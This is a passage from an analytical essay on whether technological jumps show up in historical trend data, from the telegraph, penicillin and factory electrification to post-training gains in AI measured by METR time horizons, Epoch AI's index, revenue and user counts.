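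The first transatlantic telegraph cable worked for about a month in 1858. It took 16 hours to send a message of 98 words, and a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The collection's figure of 2,085 years for this cable's jump is based on a message of 140 characters. Reliable service didn't begin until the second cable eight years later, mostly because the project had trouble finding support. The collection includes both cables, but the first has the larger jump even though it was less useful.

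Engineers can usually improve one feature a great deal if they are willing to make others worse. A jump in overall value is harder to achieve because those drawbacks count against it. A collection that mostly tracks single features will therefore tend to contain more jumps than users would have noticed.

### What the 38 trends measure

AI Impacts sorted its trends by how closely they track what people wanted from the technology. A feature, such as a ship's size, is desirable but only part of the purpose. A performance measure, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day, is roughly the purpose itself. A value measure, such as the price of a book, also accounts for costs. AI Impacts separately distinguished trends about products from those about technical results, entire industries and society.

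| Kind of trend | Trends | With a jump of 10+ years | With a jump of 100+ years | Jumps of 10+ years per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 13 | 11 | 4.6 |
| Technical features | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| All others | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

The bottom row contains all the measures of value, entire industries and society, so they make up at most 8 of the 38 trends. Output per hour across manufacturing, the measure that showed the payoff from electrification, would also belong in that row.

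Only one trend in that row had jumps. It had five, four of them larger than a century, which matches AI Impacts' results for book production in Western Europe. Those data points are 50 to 100 years apart, so the jumps may reflect the spacing more than any sudden change. Apart from that doubtful case, AI Impacts found no jumps in its broadest measures.

Six performance trends are too few to settle whether value to users grows smoothly. It may, since costs, old equipment and slow adoption can all smooth out a sudden technical improvement. But even if the six were a random sample, finding no jump of a century among them would be reasonably compatible with such jumps occurring in as many as about 40% of all trends. The six were also not chosen at random, and some of the data cover only a short period.

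### How a large payoff can leave no jump

Whether penicillin counts as a jump depends on the measure. Alexander Fleming discovered it in 1928, but doctors had very little of it until American researchers learned to mass-produce it during the Second World War. Mass production, a complementary innovation, made penicillin the standard treatment for syphilis.

AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) finds that the fall in American syphilis deaths never jumped ten years ahead of its trend. The largest jump was five years, in about 1940, before penicillin was available. Reported cases fell by around 80% over fifteen years, but no single year was more than about four years ahead of the trend.

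Cure rates don't show the improvement either. The previous treatment, a combination of arsenic and bismuth, cured over 90% of patients who completed it, while penicillin cured about 85% in an early report. However, the old treatment took about a year and had serious side effects, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough of it to be cured. Penicillin took about eight days, and nearly everyone could finish it. If these figures are comparable, the share of all patients cured rose nearly fourfold, from about 23% to 85%.

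That share would be a better measure of value, and the time, pain and risk patients bore would be better still. AI Impacts did not find suitable data on these, so it's hard to know whether penicillin would have produced a large jump even on that measure. AI Impacts doubts it, because the arsenic drug Salvarsan had been a huge improvement over mercury only about thirty years earlier.

The cotton gin has a similar problem, though there is less evidence that anything is missing. Eli Whitney's 1793 gin, a machine that separates cotton fibres from the seeds, was a jump of 10 to 25 years in pounds cleaned per worker per day, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning*. The ideal measure would be the cost of producing a dollar's worth of clean cotton, but AI Impacts did not collect data on this.

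Measuring the cotton gin's output in pounds per day might overstate its value, because the gin damaged the fibres. The measure might also understate its value, because the gin could clean short-staple cotton, which was easier to grow but had been hard to process. AI Impacts expected the benefit from short-staple cotton to arrive gradually, because the textile industry needed time to adapt to the different fibre. Its method tends to miss delayed payoffs of this kind.

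American cotton production shows little sign of a jump after Eli Whitney invented his cotton gin in 1793. It was already growing fast and kept growing at much the same pace. Most plantations had a gin of the new type within five years, but some growers still used foot-powered gins sixty years later. Perhaps production would have slowed without Whitney's gin. If so, the gin was important, but a test that detects only departures from a trend would miss it because the trend didn't change.

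### The printing press as a change of pace

The printing press had a clearer effect, but it appears as a change in growth rate. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* reports that the number of books produced in Western Europe doubled about every 104 years before Johannes Gutenberg's press and every 43 years afterwards.

The formula gives jumps of 180 years in 1500 and 138 years in 1550. AI Impacts discounts them because each data point covers a whole century of production, so a jump of a century might be imperceptible from one year to the next. If growth was steady at the new rate, each year brought about 2.4 years of progress at the old rate. Each year was therefore only about 1.4 years ahead of the trend, even though the change transformed European publishing over the next two centuries.

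A more direct measure of the printing press's effect on production might have jumped. One estimate is that the press cut the cost of making a book by a factor of about 340, mainly because workers no longer had to copy each one by hand. AI Impacts wanted to compare pages produced per worker per hour before and after Gutenberg but couldn't find the data. The prices readers paid fell much more slowly. By one estimate, they fell about fivefold in the Netherlands between 1460 and 1550, or 1.8% a year on average.

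The slower changes probably depended on complements such as new readers, whom Gutenberg could not have supplied himself. Cheaper books made learning to read more worthwhile, new readers bought more books, and larger print runs reduced prices further. AI Impacts' account covers this payoff, but its list of ten large jumps does not include the printing press.

This may be less of an omission than it seems, because AI Impacts also recorded changes of pace. By a quick count, Grace found a relatively sharp change in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Sudden jumps may often signal faster progress ahead. But because AI Impacts searched for trends with jumps, we can't use this overlap to estimate how often progress speeds up without one.

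### When waiting produces a jump

The first non-stop transatlantic flight shows how, by contrast, years of gradual progress can appear all at once. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. It would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds if it could have crossed the Atlantic, but it could fly only a few hundred feet.

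Aeroplanes then improved in both speed and range, but none could break the transatlantic record until it could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the best liner. The record jumped in a single day because aeroplanes finally had enough range for sixteen years of improvements in speed to count towards it.

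Long-range missiles are an even stronger case, because a missile that coasts for most of its flight has to move extremely fast to cross an ocean. Grace calculates a minimum of about 7,000 knots, far above the speed of any aeroplane in 1957, so the first missile with enough range was bound to break the transatlantic speed record by a huge margin. Someone could have predicted this by following the progress of rockets, but not by watching the transatlantic record alone.

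A collection of historical jumps can find a delayed payoff when its measure has a sharp entry requirement, but that payoff may not be the one most people care about. Ordinary travellers could not buy a ticket for a regular transatlantic aeroplane service until 1939, twenty years after Alcock and Brown's flight. A measure of how quickly the public could cross the ocean would place the jump much later.

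### Would factory electrification have counted?

AI Impacts did not study electrification, but we can apply its formula to John Kendrick's index of output per hour in American manufacturing, which Devine reproduces. The index was 100 in 1879, 186.6 in 1919 and 321.5 in 1929.

| | Linear trend | Exponential trend |
|---|---|---|
| Past progress per year, 1879–1919 | 2.165 points | 1.57% |
| Gain, 1919–1929 | 134.9 points | 72.3% |
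| The gain in years of past progress | 62 | 35 |
| Jump, after subtracting ten years | 52 years | 25 years |

Both answers are well above the ten-year threshold but below a century. AI Impacts would probably have used the linear trend, since it tends to treat a curve as linear unless it bends upward, and this index gained about 20 points in each of the three decades before 1919. The starting date also affects the result. Using only growth since 1899 raises the exponential figure from 25 years to about 35.

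These jumps appear only because the data points are ten years apart. If output per hour grew by the same percentage every year of the 1920s, it grew 5.6% a year. Measured against the exponential trend, each year brought 3.5 years of past progress, which put it 2.5 years ahead. Measured against the linear trend, each year was about four to seven years ahead, even with the slow growth before 1919 kept as the baseline. None of these yearly gains would have counted as a jump, and AI Impacts would normally have switched to a faster trend by the third year anyway.

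To count as a jump in a single year, output per hour would have had to rise by about 13% on the linear trend or 19% on the exponential one. Real growth was more uneven than this example assumes, so an exceptional year after a recession might have come close. Still, the same surge can count as a jump of 25 to 52 years or as no jump, depending on how often someone measured it.

The productivity surge between 1919 and 1929 may not have raised the growth rate permanently. From 1929 to 1948, output per hour grew by about 1.7% a year, close to the rate before 1919, although the Depression and the Second World War make those years hard to interpret. The level of productivity stayed high. In yearly data, the surge would therefore look like a temporary speed-up and could easily be missing from both a list of jumps and a list of permanent changes in growth rate.

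The formula misses the recovery in capital productivity, one of the clearest signs of the payoff. Capital productivity fell from 100 in 1879 to 48.9 in 1919, then rose to 74.5 in 1929. Because it had been falling before 1919, dividing the later gain by the past annual rate of change gives minus 20 years, which is meaningless. Tracking only record values, as AI Impacts did for heights and speeds, would also miss the recovery, because capital productivity was still below its 1879 level in 1937. The first year in Kendrick's series when it was higher is 1948.

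This tests the entire surge, to which higher wages and other changes also contributed. The jump from electricity alone would be smaller.

### Sempere's list of 50 technologies

AI Impacts set out to see how easily it could find large jumps, so it could not estimate how common they are. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to estimate this from a less selective list. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, he took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia page, read briefly about each, and judged whether its progress had ever been discontinuous. He thought 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably had none. He called 12 of the discontinuities big.

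Sempere didn't require numerical data, so he could include changes in price or production that would be hard to chart. His table of the underlying judgments, *Added techprior database* (2020), also records whether each discontinuity came at the beginning of the technology. Of the 12 discontinuities marked as big, 9 came later.

Some of these jumps look like delayed payoffs. Chemists had produced small amounts of aluminium by the 1820s, but it became cheap only after new refining processes that needed large amounts of electricity arrived in the 1880s. Cars existed for more than twenty years before Henry Ford's production methods made them quick to build. In both cases, the jump Sempere describes is in how cheaply or quickly something could be made, which is a much closer measure of value than the length of a ship.

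Other late jumps did not come through complements. A better nozzle made rockets far more efficient, but it improved the rocket itself. The Wright brothers count as late only because Sempere's history of aviation begins many centuries before them. Nine out of twelve therefore overestimates the share of big jumps that came through complements.

Sempere also calculated an average wait of 88 years before the first discontinuity, excluding printing, with a range of 13 to 163 years. He measured each wait from the start of the technology or from 1750, whichever was later, so the waits for older technologies partly depend on the date he chose for the start of the Industrial Revolution. The average isn't an estimate of the typical wait for a missing complement.

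Sempere's judgments are also much less reliable than measurements. Commenting on his essay, an AI Impacts researcher noted that the organisation had investigated eight of the same technologies. Sempere thought all eight plausibly had discontinuities, seven of them big, but AI Impacts had found jumps in only three. Sempere may have been too generous, as he suspected someone with his interest in the subject might be, or AI Impacts may have lacked data on the right measures. He argued that by requiring robust trends, AI Impacts excludes real jumps with poor records, such as the fall in book prices after Gutenberg.

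Another reader objected that researchers can make almost anything look continuous if they examine enough records. Specialists may watch a technology improve for years while everyone else encounters the result suddenly. This reader thought it more useful to ask whether the effects were sudden for other large groups and their decision-makers. That would also be a better test for delayed payoffs, but it would require evidence about what people knew and when they could use the technology.

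### Cost curves don't fill the gap

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database to compare six mathematical rules for forecasting costs. It included all 62 technologies with suitable data rather than looking for jumps, so it avoids AI Impacts' main selection problem.

The database measures progress only as the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, such as a transistor or a quantity of beer. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can describe a technology's performance. Unit cost reflects value better than a record height does, because buyers benefit from lower prices, but it leaves out what buyers achieve with the product. A motor could cost the same in 1929 as in 1919 and still be worth much more to a manufacturer who had since rearranged the factory around it.

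The data are also too short to cover many long delays. Each series has 10 to 39 years of annual figures, so even the longest is slightly shorter than the roughly forty years between the first factory motor and the productivity surge. To be included, a technology needed at least ten years of data on both cost and production, with the same unit throughout. These rules favour established products and may exclude a technology whose main use changed when a complement arrived.

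Simple rules produced reasonable forecasts of the costs in the database. This is good evidence that the cost of making things often falls steadily, but it doesn't show that their usefulness rises steadily too. Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* draws mostly on the same database, so its charts aren't an independent check.

*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) covers far more technologies than collections of historical jumps do, using patents to estimate how fast nearly every definable technology improves. But its estimates are average yearly rates of technical improvement, so they can't show jumps or when users began to benefit.

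### Is the omission systematic?

These collections probably leave out delayed payoffs for systematic reasons. Researchers need long series of comparable numbers, which are much easier to find for heights, speeds and unit costs than for value. Payoffs that depend on complements also tend to reach users over several years, so annual data split them into increases too small to count as jumps. A larger collection made in the same way would also leave them out.

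The choice of trends biases AI Impacts' count in the other direction. AI Impacts gathered around ninety suggestions, partly by asking people online and offering a bounty, and also searched for images of abrupt graphs. It then chose trends partly because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so it describes its results as a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in similar trends. That bound doesn't necessarily apply to measures of value, which might behave differently from records of size and speed.

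Nobody has enough data to say which bias is larger. If AI Impacts added many more measures of value, it would probably find more surges like the one in the 1920s. But the share of trends with a jump might well fall, because the broad measures it has already checked were so smooth. This supports the claim that the collection misses large payoffs, but not the claim that it makes sudden jumps look rarer than they are.

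A ten-year surge is also not very abrupt, so a count of sudden leaps could fairly leave it out. But the surge took that long partly because owners rebuilt their factories at different times. The historical collections contain few measures of value for technologies whose users could all upgrade at once, so they are weak evidence about how suddenly the payoff from such a technology would arrive.

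## Have post-training gains shown up as jumps in AI progress?

Post-training gains mostly haven't shown up as jumps in AI progress. The tenfold gain from early reasoning models equals roughly a year of ordinary progress, and the broadest measures of AI ability show progress speeding up from about 2024 without a single large jump. Scores on some narrow tests did jump, most clearly in competition mathematics. The number of people using language models also jumped, but nearly two years earlier, after ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT's training on human ratings had left many test scores unchanged.

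### How many years is a tenfold gain?

Neither Davidson and colleagues nor Epoch AI converted their compute-equivalent gains into years, but the arithmetic is short. Epoch AI defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better software. If effective compute grows by a factor of *G* every year, then:

years of progress = log(compute-equivalent gain) / log(*G*)

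*G* is hard to choose. Epoch AI's best guess is that software improves about tenfold a year. The training compute of the largest models grew roughly 4.5-fold a year for much of the past decade, and multiplying the two rates gives a *G* of about 45. But Epoch AI notes that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute. If compute stays flat, *G* is about 10.

| What grows | *G* | Reasoning training (10×) | InstructGPT at following instructions (3,900×) |
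|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 4.5 | 1.5 years | 5.5 years |
| Software only | 10 | 1.0 year | 3.6 years |
| Both | 45 | 0.6 years | 2.2 years |

The top row overstates the gain from post-training, since software has clearly improved. Excluding it leaves estimates of about seven months to a year for reasoning and two to four years for InstructGPT. The InstructGPT estimate is a minimum for one ability. On the many tests where InstructGPT showed no improvement, the gain is zero years.

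AI Impacts would then subtract the time since the previous data point, which was 20 months from GPT-3 to InstructGPT and four months from GPT-4o to the o1 preview. Even in the top row, that leaves jumps of just under four years for InstructGPT and just over one year for the o1 preview, well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires.

### Is ten years the right bar?

How much improvement ten years of progress represents depends on how fast the field grows. Before Gutenberg, book production in Western Europe doubled about every 104 years, so ten years of progress was a 7% rise. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, ten years of progress is a factor of ten billion. A post-training method could transform the industry and still fall far short of that. It seems fairer to measure a jump in AI in months of progress, or by its share of the total improvement.

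The baseline is also partly circular, because past growth in effective compute already includes earlier post-training. Each new method is therefore measured against a trend that similar methods helped set. Suppose *G* is 10 and post-training supplies a factor of 3 of that, the informal figure from Anthropic's safety policy. Without post-training, *G* would be 3.3, which makes reasoning worth 1.9 years and InstructGPT 6.9. Both results are nearly double the earlier ones but still below ten years. Nobody can currently separate post-training from the trend accurately because, as Epoch AI points out, existing estimates of software progress don't fully capture it.

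Post-training gains look much larger when measured as a share of a test's total rise. OpenAI reported that on the AIME, a 15-problem competition for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%. That gain covered 62% of the whole scale. By comparison, AI Impacts' collection includes robust jumps equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and these averaged 14% of the total progress in their trends.

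But test writers choose the range of difficulty a test covers. If the AIME also contained primary-school sums and research problems, the same improvement would have raised scores much less. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that this problem affects every measure of AI ability. To compare the sizes of improvements, we need a scale on which each unit always represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius does for temperature. He thinks no such scale exists for AI. If he is right, we can say with some confidence that one model is better than another, but whether the improvement counts as a jump depends partly on the choice of scale.

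### METR's time horizons

METR, the group that tested versions of GPT-4 on agent tasks, avoids test scores by measuring difficulty in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it does this. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives each task to an AI agent six times and fits a curve of this kind:

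probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, and *k* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If *h* is two hours and *k* is 1, the agent succeeds at 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. The two hours are a person's working time, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon also can't replace an employee for two hours, because METR's testers start with no knowledge of the project, as a new freelancer would.

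ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gives doubling times for the horizon up to August 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, give the latest one.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average to 2025 | About 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | About 185 days | 3.9 times |
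| January to August 2025 | About 135 days | 6.5 times |
| November 2026 | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025, which is a clear bend in the trend. A jump is much harder to find, even when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's o1 preview had a horizon of about 22 minutes in September 2024. That was almost exactly on trend compared with the best model then available, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't a reasoning model and had reached about 18 minutes in June. Compared with its predecessor GPT-4o, which had a horizon of about 9 minutes in May, the o1 preview was five months ahead of trend, because it made nine months of progress at the long-run pace in four months.

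The following year was similar. ryan_greenblatt had thought that much more reinforcement learning might produce eight-hour time horizons by August 2025, but GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. He concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before, but without any very large jumps.

A better candidate is Claude Opus 4.6. In January 2026, when Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and reached about twelve hours. That put it six months ahead of trend if horizons double every seven months, or three months ahead at the faster pace of 2025. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model could have been anywhere from two months behind the seven-month trend to nearly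 two years ahead of it. Individual jumps of a few months are too small to detect in these data.

### How firm is the bend?

Long tasks are scarce, and for many of them, the time a human would need is only a guess. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable on its older set of tasks, so it has added harder tasks. It had already changed the set in January 2026, when METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of 33 models. Some older models, such as GPT-3, could not run without major changes to the scaffolding. The new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error.

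The doubling time seems more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between testers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount doesn't change how fast they grow. He couldn't rule out a bias that grows with task length, which could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best testers.

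Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found such a distortion at the short end. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take 30. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, so if anything their horizons should have grown unusually fast then and more slowly afterwards. They instead grew faster afterwards, so correcting for the distortion would probably make the later bend sharper.

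The tasks are still a narrow sample of what people do. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to self-driving, computer use and other fields, with less reliable data. METR found similar exponential growth in these fields, but very different horizons. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also tested work that requires judgment by having models design new AI tests for its researchers, who found none of the tests useful.

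### The same bend in a broader index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks, so it depends less on software. It treats each score as the result of a contest between a model's ability, *C*, and a benchmark's difficulty, *D*:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

The constant *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Because many models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, Epoch AI can place them all on one scale, even those with no benchmark in common. It set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

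In late 2025 Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to the best scores over time and estimated the date of the bend from the data. In the best fit, the top score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The same method found a smaller speed-up, of about 40%, in METR's time horizons in October 2024.

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, and someone who can choose the date of the bend will often find a convincing bend in random noise. A strict test would generate many artificial series with a steady trend, find the best bend in each, and count how often that bend was as sharp as the one in the real data. There are also few record-setting models. Still, two measures that use different methods both show faster progress from 2024, and METR's later data show another speedup.

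The index also shows that the size of a jump depends on the baseline. On Anthropic's similar index, o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, released eleven months earlier. If a point means about the same on both indexes, o3 was nearly two years ahead of the pace before April 2024, but only about half a year ahead of the faster pace after it. Using the later pace as the baseline hides most of the jump because that pace already includes the recent speed-up.

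### Did reasoning training cause the bend?

The timing partly supports a link to post-training. Epoch AI noted that the speed-up roughly coincided with reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, but its best estimate of when the speed-up began is five months before the o1 preview. That estimate is based on so few models that it could easily be off by five months.

Comparisons between tests are better evidence. On a practice version of the AIME, a mathematics competition, Epoch AI found that models without reasoning training were improving fairly slowly, while reasoning models scored far above them. On GeoBench, where a model guesses where a photograph was taken, both groups followed about the same trend. A general improvement in models should have raised scores on both tests, so reasoning training is very likely part of the cause of the jump, at least for mathematics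 and similar subjects.

Post-training explains less of what happened in 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, a period that already included the first reasoning models. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to OpenAI's figures, pretraining also improved much faster in 2026. Post-training may have contributed indirectly by making models good enough at programming to help with the research, which is different from unlocking abilities in an existing base model.

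Whether Anthropic's progress looks like a jump or a bend also depends on which models are counted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single step at Claude Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged. Once he includes the company's internal models, that argument no longer works, and progress appears to have sped up. When a company holds a model back, steady progress can look sudden to outsiders.

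The contribution from reinforcement learning may also be temporary. Suppose its share of a company's training compute grows fiftyfold in two years, from 1% to 50%. That share can then at most double, so compute for reinforcement learning has to grow at roughly the same pace as total training compute from then on. A large one-off gain spread over two years would look just like a permanent change in growth rate until it ended, as the surge in factory productivity did in the 1920s.

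### Why narrow tests jump and broad indexes don't

A smooth trend in time horizons can produce a sudden change on any one kind of task. With *k* again set at 1, the formula above implies that the horizon must grow 81-fold for success on a given task to rise from 10% to 90%. That takes a little over three and a half years if the horizon doubles every seven months, and less than two if it doubles every 3.6 months. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) describes METR's results as evidence that AI surges from almost never succeeding at tasks to almost always succeeding, then presents research against that view. A broad index averages over many kinds of task that change at different times, much as national output averaged over factories that rebuilt in different years.

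The AIME leap was faster than this, taking only months. AIME problems are all similar and suit reinforcement learning unusually well. Gains differed a lot even among tests that suit reasoning. Epoch AI found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's compute-equivalent gain was four times as large on the practice AIME as on PhD-level science questions. At tenfold growth a year, that difference equals about seven months of progress. OpenAI's o1 preview reportedly brought minimal improvement in personal writing and editing, so a novelist might not have noticed the jump that AIME scores showed.

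Benchmark scores can also improve faster than performance on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's real horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Part of the gap may arise because the extrapolated horizons were converted from scores on a general index, not measured directly by METR. But if real task lengths are growing more slowly, part of the acceleration in test results hasn't yet shown up in real work, even at the companies that build the models.

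### Users and revenue jumped at a different time

Revenue and user numbers are closer measures of the value people get from AI. OpenAI's revenue was reportedly about $28 million in 2022. The later figures in the table come from the company and show its annualized revenue at the end of each year.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI revenue | $28 million | $2 billion | $6 billion | Over $20 billion |
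| Growth on the year before | – | About 70 times | 3 times | Over 3 times |

The first growth figure is somewhat too high, because it compares a whole year's revenue with a year-end rate. Even so, if revenue had already been tripling every year, a 70-fold rise would have been nearly four years of growth in one. Growth hardly changed pace over the next two years, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its annualized revenue had grown more than tenfold in each of the previous three years, which is very fast growth but also not a jump.

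ChatGPT's user numbers followed a similar pattern. By OpenAI's count, it had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 200 million in August 2024, 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million in October 2025. The doublings took about nine, six and eight months. Growth was a little quicker after the o1 preview, but reasoning models probably didn't contribute much. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August 2025 that before GPT-5 fewer than 1% of free users, and about 7% of Plus subscribers, used a reasoning model on a given day. A new image generator in the spring of 2025 probably attracted far more people than reasoning models did.

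We shouldn't credit the whole leap of 2023 to post-training. OpenAI began charging for ChatGPT in February and released GPT-4, which had a much better base model, in March. The free chat window also contributed to the leap. Any popular new product goes from no users to many, so a count that starts at its launch is bound to show a jump. AI Impacts couldn't apply its formula here because there was no earlier trend to compare with.

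The larger commercial jump followed the training method that improved test scores less. Training on human ratings did not raise scores on many benchmarks, but it made language models usable by people who had never written a prompt, and the market for such models grew from almost nothing to billions of dollars within about a year. Reasoning training produced the most impressive test results of the period, but mainly on problems that few ChatGPT users had.
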